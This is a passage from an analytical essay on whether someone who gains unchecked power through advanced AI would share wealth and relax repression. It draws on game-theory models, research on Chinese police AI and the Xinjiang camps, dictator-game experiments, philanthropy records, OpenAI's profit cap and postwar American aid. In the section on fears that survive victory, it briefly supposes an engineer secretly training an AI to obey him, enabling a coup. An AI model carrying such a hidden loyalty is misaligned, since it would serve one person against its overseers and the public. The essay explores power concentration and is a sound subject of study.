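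A simplified version with invented payoff formulas shows what this could mean for a victor. Let *p* be the chance that the opposition mounts a challenge and *r* the chance that repression blocks it. Both sides value power at 1. Repression reduces the government's payoff by *kr*²/2, and effort reduces the opposition's by *mp*²/2. When each side chooses its best response to the other, *r* = 1/(1 + *km*) and *p* = *k*/(1 + *km*).

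| Situation | *k* | *m* | Repression (*r*) | Opposition (*p*) | Chance of overthrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Repression becomes 100 times cheaper | 0.01 | 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Opposition becomes 100 times harder | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Both changes together | 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The safest ruler in the table is also the most repressive. His country is almost completely calm, but only because he represses. If he stopped, the opposition would raise *p* to 100% and overthrow him. If opposition were 100 times harder instead, he could stop repressing and his risk would barely change. With both changes together, he is 100 times safer than at the starting point and represses exactly as much.

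A victor's safety would lead to freedom only if it didn't depend on repression. Robot soldiers that no crowd could defeat might make him safe without it, but if he relied on a system that arrests people before they can form a crowd, he would have to keep repressing them to stay safe.

The best evidence on AI surveillance in practice comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues linked records of local unrest to police purchases of facial-recognition AI and to the software that the suppliers produced. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

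After an episode of unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the next quarter, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it. Places with unrest might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather, and the results were similar.

To test whether police AI worked, the study looked at how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, since police buy it where they expect trouble. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that had already built up more police AI, while AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference.

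The purchases also helped improve the technology. *AI-tocracy* counts a police contract as politically motivated if the area had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after winning its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

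The rule's *c* fell, since police agencies that bought more of this AI hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI. Their records of unrest come from a database of news reports, and Davenport warns that newspapers tend to miss small events, so some unrest may have gone uncounted. Their main results also don't show whether the police left people alone once a place had become quiet, as Alexander's argument implies they would under a fully secure ruler.

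### What the Uyghur camps were for

Alexander's example of the Uyghur camps, which he attributes to fear of revolt, is a partial test. According to New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang*, the authorities have detained over a million people in Xinjiang without trial since 2016, mostly Uyghurs. They have also covered the region with checkpoints and high-tech surveillance. Beijing says it is detecting early signs of radicalisation and educating people at risk before they commit attacks.

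That official account gives fear as the reason for the policy, but a government accused of mass repression has good reason to claim this whatever its motives. Davenport's idea of a licence applies here, because calling a policy counterterrorism makes it easier to defend.

Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici offer independent support for the fear explanation in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020). Earlier explanations for the sharp change in China's policy toward Uyghurs in 2017–18 pointed to ethnic unrest, a shift in minority policy and a new regional leader. Greitens, Lee and Yazici add that Chinese leaders had become more worried about Uyghurs' contacts with militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and had come to see China's Muslims as more vulnerable to recruitment. Officials wanted to inoculate the whole population against an "infection",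 which would explain why they re-educated so many people who had no record of violence.

Even so, Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population and were never going to overthrow the Communist Party. Its leaders feared attacks and the loss of control over a border region. A ruler completely safe from overthrow could still have those fears, although AI that could stop attacks as they began might ease those fears too.

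Other scholars put more weight on assimilation. James Leibold, who studies Chinese ethnic policy, connects the campaign to Xi's wider effort to merge the country's ethnic groups into a single national culture. The camps taught Mandarin and loyalty to the Party and pressed people to give up religious habits, which goes well beyond what catching bombers requires. In 2020 the authorities also replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in several school subjects in Inner Mongolia, where there had been no comparable violence.

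The two explanations overlap. Party leaders may want a uniform nation partly because they think a divided one could break apart, as the Soviet Union did. If that were their only reason, complete security would make assimilation pointless. But if they also think a uniform nation is better in itself, security would make it easier to achieve.

Events after the danger receded help separate the motives. In 2019, Chinese officials said that Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack, and later that everyone in the camps had "graduated". But many Uyghurs remained in prison on long sentences, and the Mandarin schooling continued. This counts somewhat against Alexander, but officials may believe that the attacks would resume if they relaxed. The example supports his claim that fear was one cause of the camps better than his claim that a secure ruler would have no use for them.

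### The struggle before the victory

Nobody starts out as an unchecked victor. While several groups still have a chance of winning, the prospect of abundance can make them fight harder. Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, show this with a model of many identical people who compete for a common pool of resources. Each person's share of the pool equals their share of everyone's total effort. People who get more to consume now are more likely to survive into the next period, and consumption matters most for survival when resources are scarce. With a large population, the fraction of time that everyone spends competing is

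*R* = [*α* + *q*′(*E*) × *E* × (*v* − *x*)] / *γ*,

up to a maximum of 1. Here *E* is the amount of resources per person today, and *q*(*E*) is the chance of surviving on that amount. The values of surviving and dying are *v* and *x*, while *α* and *γ* measure how much people care about consumption and leisure.

If people expect a richer future, *v* rises and so does *R*. The extra competition is pure waste, because the pool doesn't grow and identical people still get equal shares. Grossman and Mendoza show that this waste can outweigh the benefit of the richer future, a result they call the "paradox of anticipated abundance".

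The paradox depends on how scarce resources are today. Raising *v* by one unit adds *q*(*E*), the chance of living to enjoy it, to each person's expected utility and subtracts *q*′(*E*) × *E* in lost leisure. If people are close to starving, with a 30% chance of survival, and *q*′(*E*) × *E* is 0.5, each extra unit of future wealth leaves them worse off by 0.2. If they have a 95% chance of survival and *q*′(*E*) × *E* is 0.05, they gain 0.9.

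No leading AI power is close to starving, so the paradox may not apply to them literally. But a government or company might think it has to grab chips, talent or territory now to matter at all when the boom arrives, and this would play the same role as survival in the model. Drexler drew the opposite lesson from the same prospect of abundance because he thought the rivals could agree to share the boom. Whether the model or Drexler is right depends mostly on whether each side believes it will get a share without fighting.

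The same logic can make a ruler harsher towards his own people. As victory nears, *V* rises while he can still lose, which puts him in the middle row of the table of three rulers. By the time he wins, he may have an enormous surveillance system and an official list of enemies. The argument for a kind victor then depends on him dismantling that system, which is harder than never building it.

### Would a safe regime relax?

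The best case that he would dismantle it depends on everyone knowing that he is safe. Protest is dangerous to an ordinary dictator because it shows discontented people how many others agree with them, and they might then act together. If everyone knows that acting together can't work, and knows that everyone else knows it, a protest is just people standing in a square. Tiny drones could stop anyone who tried serious violence, so the ruler would have less need to police what people say or think. He might forbid only violent rebellion, which would leave people with far more freedom than many have in China today. (He would still have to watch everyone closely enough to know when to send the drones.)

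The main objection is that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed, even when they seemed firmly in control. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, which draws on episodes from 1976 to 2006, describes repression as slow to adapt and unlikely to change unless something disturbs the group in power. Sanctions, international law and military intervention did not have the expected effect, but democratisation helped to reduce and end repression. An unchecked victor could decide never to democratise, and nobody could replace him.

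This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of those regimes was safe from losing power. Davenport describes a common view among scholars that when autocrats ease repression, citizens take the opportunity to challenge them, and the regime may fall. A dictator who has seen this happen elsewhere will keep repressing out of fear, however solid his position looks to outsiders. So Alexander's theory also predicts that past regimes would rarely ease repression. This applies to the rich oil monarchies that still jail critics, since their rulers can lose power too.

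Repression can also continue out of habit. Dissent reliably brings repression, but Davenport found that repression sometimes reduces dissent, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. In *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Loyle examine US government records on the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and ask why governments keep repressing when the results are so uncertain. Governments in general may do so partly because policies gain momentum. Davenport notes that after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wrote their response into laws and the routines of many organisations, and he asks when the sense of threat would fade.

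AI would probably weaken this kind of momentum. Human secret police have careers and budgets to protect, and they can keep finding enemies for as long as the ruler believes their reports. An obedient AI would stop when he told it to. But that doesn't help if the ruler himself is in the habit of looking for enemies. After 30 years of looking for traitors, he may not feel safe just because his AI tells him he is.

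Davenport's review reports two other findings that bear on what a secure autocrat would do. Some researchers find "more murder in the middle", meaning that full democracies are the least repressive, full autocracies also repress relatively little, and regimes in between repress the most. This is mildly encouraging, since secure rulers seem to need less violence, but it could also mean that their subjects are too frightened to challenge them. The second, more worrying finding is that, among the parts of democracy researchers have compared, limits on the executive do the most to reduce repression. An unchecked victor would be free of those limits as well as the danger that leads rulers to repress.

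### Fears that survive victory

Some threats could remain after every rival state has surrendered. If the victor is a party, a company or a government, outsiders may be unable to overthrow it, but each of its members is still in danger from the others. Judging by Svolik's figures, most of the danger would come from these insiders. Someone has to be able to give the AI orders, and anyone who can change who that is can carry out a coup without soldiers. An engineer might also have secretly trained the AI to obey him. The leader would then have reason to spy on his colleagues, and on ordinary people too if his colleagues could use them against him.

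A single ruler avoids some of this but still faces the problem of succession. If he names an heir, that person gains from his death, and if he doesn't, everyone near him has a reason to prepare for a struggle to replace him. Medicine that kept him alive for centuries would delay the problem, but it would also leave an ambitious heir with nothing to gain by waiting.

Private individuals pose a different kind of threat. An advanced economy might let a small group build a rival superintelligence or an engineered plague, and the victor's army would be no defence if he found out too late. If each of 8 billion people had an independent 1 in 10 billion chance per year of succeeding at something like this, the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year would be about 55%.

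Even a kind ruler would want to prevent that, and so would most of his subjects. He could perhaps do it with little loss of freedom by controlling advanced chips and laboratories and leaving speech and worship alone. But if watching everyone's conversations costs almost nothing and lowers the risk slightly further, then under the rule he should do that as well. How far he goes depends on how much he minds intruding on people, so goodwill is still needed.

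Fear of overthrow also gives the victor a reason to withhold some gifts. Food and medicine wouldn't help anyone overthrow him, but a star system contains enough energy and material to build a rival civilisation. News of a revolt at Proxima Centauri would take more than four years to reach Earth, and his response would take at least as long to arrive. If he handed out stars as freely as Alexander imagines, he would create the only people who might one day be able to challenge him. He could protect himself by having his own AI run each settlement, but then the settlers would not really control what he had given them.

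## Whether people who can give cheaply do give

The argument's third premise is that a victor who no longer fears overthrow will want to share. Nobody has seen an unchecked ruler of the world make this choice, but researchers have watched thousands of people divide small sums with strangers, and some of billionaires' giving is on public record.

### Dividing money with a stranger

In the *dictator game*, a researcher hands one person some money, often about $10, and tells her that she may pass any part of it to someone else, usually an anonymous stranger, who has no say in the decision. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers. Dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, and 36% gave nothing. About one in six split it evenly, and about one in twenty gave it all away.

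The 36% who keep the whole $10 matter most, because no amount of wealth makes a ruler with no goodwill generous. But keeping the $10 doesn't prove that someone has no goodwill. In the standard game, giving the stranger a dollar costs the dictator a dollar. Someone who values a stranger's dollar a tenth as much as her own will keep everything, yet she would give up a dollar to bring him $1,000.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied how much the other person received for each dollar the dictator gave up. In some rounds, it was three dollars. Almost a quarter of the participants still kept everything in every round. A victor could give at a far better rate than three to one, so the share of people who would give nothing in his position is presumably below a quarter, but the experiment doesn't show how far below.

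A ruler also has far more to divide than players in a dictator game. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes, with 3,233 participants in all. Larger stakes reduced the share that players gave in the dictator game by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, which is a guess, the average share would fall from 28% to about 25%.

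The effect seems to be larger when the stakes differ more. Larney and colleagues estimate that making the stakes 100 times larger lowers the share given by 0.44 standard deviations. With the same guess, a dictator who gives $2.80 out of $10 would give about $170 out of $1,000. That is a smaller share but much more money, and a victor's subjects need a certain amount to live well, whatever share of his wealth that is.

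Extending the estimate to a victor's stakes would be a mistake. It would put the average share at zero once the stakes were about 60,000 times larger, but no dictator game in the analysis went beyond 100 times. The median "high" stake was $20. The most extreme, in Bangladesh, was 100 days' wages, and giving fell sharply. But only 45 people took part in that version, and in a second version, where dictators took money from the other person instead of giving it, higher stakes made little difference.

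The related ultimatum game lets the other person refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Offers in industrialised countries average 40–50% of the sum, and Larney and colleagues found that higher stakes had almost no effect on them. So some of this apparent generosity is fear of refusal, which wouldn't motivate a victor whose subjects can't refuse.

A victor can also take what his subjects already have. In an experiment by John List (2007), about seven in ten dictators gave something when they could only give. When they could also take up to $5 from the other person, only about one in ten gave anything. Engel had reported that the option to take made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed his data and found that it clearly reduced giving. List's result was less bleak when people had worked for their money, as most dictators then neither gave nor took.

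Being watched also matters. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) offered players in a $10 dictator game $9 to leave, in which case the other person would never learn of the game. More than a quarter accepted, although they could have stayed and kept the whole $10. They apparently wanted to avoid disappointing the other person, and a ruler surrounded by machines may never have to see such disappointment.

The laboratory experiment closest to a rich ruler's situation had an encouraging result. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) gave Dutch millionaires €100 to divide with a person on a low income, and the millionaires gave away about 71% on average, far more than ordinary participants do. Because €100 is nearly nothing to a millionaire, this comes close to testing whether people give when giving is cheap. However, the money was a windfall from the researchers, not part of the millionaires' own fortunes.

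People behaved worse when they had power over a group. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2015), leaders set payments for themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice more often paid themselves extra in ways that reduced the group's total. Those who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but having power made them behave worse too.

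These experiments show that many people give without having to, but not what someone would do after ten years of absolute rule. Most participants were students randomly assigned the role of dictator, and all of them lived in countries with police and courts.

### What the very rich give away

The consultancy Bridgespan estimated that American families worth over $500 million gave about 1.2% of their assets to charity in 2017. Shares have returned several times that in a typical year, so a family can keep giving at this rate and still get richer. MacKenzie Scott, one of the fastest givers, had donated more than $26 billion by the end of 2025 and still had around $30 billion.

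A victor who gave away 1.2% of world output each year could pay everyone the $40,000 basic income once the economy was roughly 200 to 300 times its 2017 size. So the rate at which the rich give now would eventually be enough if the money went to everyone, which at present it mostly doesn't. Large donors favour universities, hospitals, museums and their own foundations, and even rich governments spend well under 1% of national income on foreign aid.

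The Giving Pledge tests whether rich people keep a promise to give more. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and signatories make a legally non-binding promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, reviewed the record in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 American signatories from 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. Only one living couple among the original signatories, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Of 22 American signatories who had died, eight had kept the promise.

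The organisation that runs the pledge called the report misleading and its data incomplete. Some estates take years to settle, and living signatories have not yet broken any promise. Even by the report's own figures, the original group had given about $206 billion, but about 80% of it went to private foundations, which can hold it for decades. A promise to give by the time one dies would also mean very little if medicine let the donor live for a thousand years.

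### A moon from one of Amodei's galaxies

Scott Alexander thinks even modest pledges would be enough to provide for everyone else. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) addresses a worry he attributes to well-off people in Silicon Valley, that anyone who isn't very rich before AI transforms the economy will join a "permanent underclass". He calls futures in which a few oligarchs own everything a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and plenty for all, and he expects people to be fine even there. Because Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, Alexander says the worst case is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

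A tenth of a galaxy like ours contains at least 10 billion stars, which is more than one for every person alive.

Alexander makes the argument less playfully in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would be enough to keep people as well off as they are now, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be. Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Many people who are getting rich from AI say they want to give money away later, and Alexander expects them to give enough. He admits that workers who lose their jobs early could suffer badly before the growth arrives.

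His lower figure would give people less than it seems to. After hundredfold growth, dividing 1% of world output equally would give each person today's world average, about $14,000 a year. That would transform the lives of the poorest people but mean a steep fall in income for the readers he is reassuring.

The 25% that goes through government is also poor evidence of generosity, since governments collect it by law from people who may not want to pay. Voters can demand it because they can remove politicians who refuse. An unchecked victor could abolish taxes and elections, which leaves the 2% as a guide to what people do by choice.

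A more basic difficulty is that Alexander's example has many magnates. Suppose each of 20 magnates owns a few galaxies and has an independent 20% chance of being generous enough to house everyone. The chance that at least one of them is that generous is about 99%. If a single victor with the same odds owns everything, the chance is 20%. Amodei's pledge is some evidence about a future in which he owns galaxies, but not about one in which somebody else has taken them.

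Shared ownership of space would also need someone to enforce it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers what could happen without enforcement. In one example, a settler called Earl keeps his side of a bargain with Andy for 2 million years before finding out that Andy cheated. Even if Earl then stops, Andy has already gained a lot, and the news may take even longer to reach anyone else who might trade with him. One remedy, which the essay takes from the plan *AI 2040*, is to require every probe sent to settle space to carry an AI that protects property rights. Whoever controls those AIs would then decide whether people keep what they own in space.

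### Is a permanent underclass acceptable if it is rich?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* started a related argument about how much inequality people should accept. It lays out, year by year, what a group of AI forecasters recommend that governments do, and they stress that it is not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and monitor each other's data centres. Voters then choose a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

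The dispute concerns the epilogue, which describes who gets the galaxies. Alexander says the forecasters moved this material out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. In the epilogue, ordinary people receive claims on space and may sell them. People who were rich before superintelligence buy many of these claims, so the distribution of wealth in the 2030s permanently affects who owns the universe. The poorest people are still far richer than anyone is today.

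Supporters think this is a small drawback in a future that avoids both extinction and tyranny. They also doubt that any government would accept massive redistribution, so a plan that requires it might never be carried out. Alexander accepts that inequality could last forever and that a neighbour's "20% bigger moon" might bother some people, but he points out that there are many ways to be admired besides being rich.

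Critics reply that even someone who has every luxury could want more resources in order to live longer. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and that energy could keep a mind running. If so, the owner of a thousand galaxies would live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Critics add that poor people in rich countries still die of untreated illness and homelessness, although their countries are wealthier than anyone could have imagined 500 years ago.

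Much of this disagreement depends on whether people's wants have a limit. If a million comfortable years are nearly as good as a billion, the poorest person in the epilogue has little to complain about, but if each extra year is worth as much as the last, he is missing almost everything he could have had. Some cosmologists estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or around two and a half for each person now alive. A moon would be a tiny gift compared with that equal share, even though it would make its owner richer than any king in history.

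Critics also propose ways to prevent the division from becoming permanent without taking anything from the rich. One is to ban people from selling their shares of space, much as they can't sell their organs or themselves. Critics cite Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and a few men ended up owning the companies. Another is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and decide about the rest later. But a ban on sales would stop some trades that benefit both sides, and later rounds of allocation would reward anyone who had made many copies of himself.

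All of these proposals assume that people can still make rules that bind the rich. Under an unchecked victor, they would be requests.

### Promises made before the windfall

Promising to share future profits costs a company less before anyone knows who will win. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors built a proposal on this idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would legally commit to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits, measured as a share of world output. In an illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on everything above that.

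A company whose profits equalled 5% of world output would owe about 0.8% of world output, or nearly $1 trillion a year at the economy's present size. One whose profits equalled half of world output would owe almost 22% of world output.

A company might agree to this for selfish reasons. If it thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning that much, promising to give away half the prize has an expected cost of only 0.05% of the prize, and the company immediately gains goodwill from employees, customers and governments. Drexler's case for early bargains relied on the same timing.

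A windfall clause is hardest to keep when payment comes due, because the company then owes half of everything and has already had the benefits of promising. Courts could enforce the clause against an ordinary company, however rich, but they could not force payment from one that controlled an army of robots. The clause therefore helps most if a company becomes very rich but remains weaker than the state.

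OpenAI's profit cap was the best-known real example of such a promise. In 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take outside investment. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and promised the nonprofit everything above the limits. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's board. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

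Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for the total that the old limits would have allowed investors and employees. It leaves out the warrant and any later share issues.

| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
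| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

On these numbers, the nonprofit gains from the change if the company ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion and loses if it ends up worth more. The loss is greatest in the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

OpenAI's defence is that building advanced AI takes enormous amounts of capital, which investors provide more readily on normal terms. In a letter to employees in May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap made sense when it seemed one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. The foundation also became one of the richest charities in history and announced $25 billion of spending on health and protecting society from AI's dangers.

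Critics, including the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), argue that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was meant to ensure that humanity received most of the gains from AGI. In their view, OpenAI gave up the cap for investors' benefit just as those gains began to look possible.

Altman's reason is fair for a competitive market. But he said the cap made sense if there was a single winner, and OpenAI no longer has a cap, so in that case his reason supports the critics. It is also discouraging that OpenAI dropped the promise while it still had competitors and needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. An unchecked victor would need nobody's approval. Still, those officials won some concessions, and the company did not keep everything.

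### The person who wins is not a random person

Experimenters choose the dictators in dictator games at random, but power attracts some people more than others. Davidson expects that anyone who seized the world for himself and a small group would be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse). He argues that people vary enormously in kindness, so a strong enough selection effect could lead to a victor from the least kind end of the range.

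Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 person in 100 is seriously malevolent. If such people are 20 times as likely as everyone else to end up with absolute power, the chance that the winner is one of them is about 17%. If they are 100 times as likely, the chance is about 50%.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made the fullest case for taking this seriously in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They add sadism to the list of traits and argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had several of them to an unusual degree. Most highly psychopathic people are too impulsive to get far and often end up in prison. Althaus and Baumann worry about those with enough self-control to plan for years, hide their intentions and betray allies at the right moment. Such people are hard to identify in advance, so the paper recommends research into tests that a clever manipulator can't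 cheat.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests a weaker effect. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined studies of psychopathic traits and leadership and found that people with more of these traits were only very slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07, and were slightly worse at the job. But becoming a manager doesn't require seizing power by force, and voters and boards screen out some of the worst candidates. Someone who planned to seize the world would have to overcome far stronger moral objections, including his own. The head of a successful AI company would also have to risk prison when he could simply stay extremely rich.

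So it matters how the victor gained power. A president whose country happened to win the AI race had to win elections and may never have wanted to rule the world, while someone who secretly reprogrammed a company's AI to obey him has shown that he is willing to deceive others to gain power.

Davidson suggests that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how strongly he feels bound to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom, and only partly on his long-term goals. Anyone who cares only about results has some reason to want control, even if the results he wants are good. On this view, a coup is strong evidence that the winner breaks rules and weaker evidence that he wishes people harm. That is fairly reassuring about wealth, since someone can ignore the law and still want everyone fed. It is less reassuring about freedom, because the winner has already failed to respect other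 people's choices by seizing power.

Someone who agrees with all this can still doubt that the result would be hellish. Davidson notes that most humans like normal things such as happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship, though some also want awful things. Even a fairly nasty victor would probably want good company, entertainment and comfort, and he could have these without hurting anybody. A narcissist might even enjoy giving everyone a moon, because everyone would be grateful to him.

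But ordinary tastes are mostly about what a person wants for himself. A man can love his own children and feel nothing for a stranger's. The narcissist may give someone a moon and take it back when that person jokes about him. A person with normal pleasures may also believe his old enemies deserve to suffer.

Each succession adds another chance of a malevolent ruler. If each ruler, chosen independently, has a 10% chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least one of ten is malevolent is about 65%, and one could take back everything the others had given.

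## How dominant states have treated people in their power

The victor might also be a government. Governments have often ruled people who could not vote them out, so their record is another test of whether the powerful share when they can afford to. No state has ever been an unchecked victor, and none has been nearly as rich as this hypothetical one. The closest comparisons are states that dominated a defeated enemy, a trade or a colony, and some of them behaved well.

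### The United States and defeated Germany

The United States came out of the Second World War with a lead in wealth that no country has had since. Estimates of its share of world output in 1945 range from about a third to a half. The country also had the world's only nuclear weapons until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was still far from decisive power. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. A few people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. American leaders never made that threat, but their restraint is weak evidence of goodwill, because a war with so few bombs would have been long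 and very bloody.

The Allies' power over Germany was closer to complete, because Germany had surrendered unconditionally and they governed it directly. In September 1944 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, had proposed stripping it of heavy industry, and Roosevelt and Churchill had initialled a memorandum about making it "primarily agricultural and pastoral". Roosevelt backed away after the plan leaked to the newspapers. But in April 1945 American commanders still received a directive to do nothing to revive the German economy beyond preventing disease and unrest. The occupiers capped steel production, and in parts of western Germany the official ration fell to about 1,000 calories a day in 1946.

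By 1947, industrial output in Germany's western zones was only 34% of its 1938 level, according to Eichengreen's *Lessons from the Marshall Plan* (2010). He attributes this to general disorganisation, price controls and rationing as well as the occupiers' limits on industry. Those limits were also expensive for the victors. American and British taxpayers had to feed Germans whom the occupiers would not let earn a living, and neighbouring countries needed German coal and steel. In July 1947, Washington issued a new directive that treated a productive Germany as necessary for Europe's recovery.

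The United States then gave 16 European countries, including West Germany, about $13.3 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1951, mostly as grants. Eichengreen puts this at roughly 2% of US output, which fits the first year better than the whole period. US output was around $270 billion in 1948, so the aid averaged about 1.2% a year over the four years. Either figure is several times the share that rich countries give in aid today, even though Americans were much poorer then.

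Some of the most valuable American help to Europe after the Second World War cost the Americans almost nothing. De Long and Eichengreen find that Marshall Plan aid was too small to have sped up recovery much by paying for investment and repairs. They think the conditions attached to the aid mattered more, because those conditions pushed European governments away from economic controls and towards markets. For Germans, permission to produce steel again may have been worth more than the grants.

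The occupiers had kept the limits partly because Germany's neighbours feared its heavy industry. Eichengreen argues that the European Coal and Steel Community, which let those countries monitor the industry together, made it possible to lift the limits without alarming them. This fits Alexander's view that rulers relax restrictions once they feel safe. But by then the occupiers also had a use for a strong West Germany, whereas an unchecked victor might not need the people he had beaten.

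### Goodwill or fear of Moscow?

West Germany was useful to the United States mainly because of the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) calls the growing threat of communism "perhaps the chief concern" behind the aid. Large communist parties in France and Italy looked as if they might come to power. The United States also wanted customers for its exports. Truman had to persuade a Republican Congress, many of whose members doubted that more foreign aid was necessary. The Europeans asked for $19 billion and got about two-thirds of it.

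Americans had also been generous before the Cold War began. They paid nearly three-quarters of the cost of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which the Allies founded in 1943. It sent food, medicine and machinery to war-damaged countries, including Poland, Yugoslavia and Soviet Ukraine. Fear of Moscow can't explain gifts to Soviet Ukraine. But Washington soon stopped paying, partly because so much of the aid was going to countries under communist control. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore helped end this programme and start a larger one for different people.

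Marshall's offer did not formally exclude the Soviet Union. Moscow refused to take part, saying it would have to reveal its economic plans, and pressed its satellites to refuse too.

The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry but behaved very differently. By some estimates, the factories, goods and forced payments it took from Eastern Europe after the war were worth about as much as the aid the United States gave Western Europe. So having a rival does not by itself make a state generous. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry, while the American economy had boomed, which supports the idea that wealth makes generosity easier. But the two countries also had very different governments, and Truman had to answer to voters in a way that Stalin did not.

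The Americans, British and French also gave West Germans political freedom. In 1949, West Germans elected a parliament under a constitution that German politicians had written within limits set by the three governments. This cost the occupiers little money, but they accepted a real risk that the voters would choose badly. The freedom was conditional until 1955, because the occupiers kept the power to intervene.

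### Foreign aid once the rival was gone

The end of the Cold War offers a cleaner test of whether rich countries give aid when they have no rival. For about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and its allies had no serious competitor. If they had been giving mainly out of goodwill, aid should have held steady or risen as they grew richer.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks aid as a share of donors' combined national income.

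| Year | Aid as a share of donors' income |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.33% |
| 1997 | 0.22% |
| 2005 | 0.32% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

The share fell by a third within five years. American aid fell further, from about 0.21% of national income in 1990 to about 0.09% in 1997. Budget deficits and doubts about whether aid worked contributed, but many governments in Africa had received money mainly for taking a side in the Cold War, which was now over.

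The recovery after 1997 is harder to explain by rivalry. Some of it was debt relief for Iraq, and some was a response to the September 2001 attacks. But it also included PEPFAR, a programme that President George W. Bush started in 2003 to pay for HIV treatment, mostly in Africa. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives, and nobody was competing with the United States to treat those patients.

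In 2025, aid fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the fall. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a third consecutive annual fall in 2026. Donors have cut aid three years in a row only once before, from 1992 to 1995.

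These cuts came at a time of intense rivalry with China and Russia. The OECD lists geopolitical tension and pressure to spend more on defence among the causes, along with tight budgets and a preference for spending at home. Competition for influence can therefore reduce or redirect aid as well as increase it. Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, received $44.9 billion in 2025 from donor countries and European Union institutions, much of it in loans. The world's least developed countries together received $28.1 billion.

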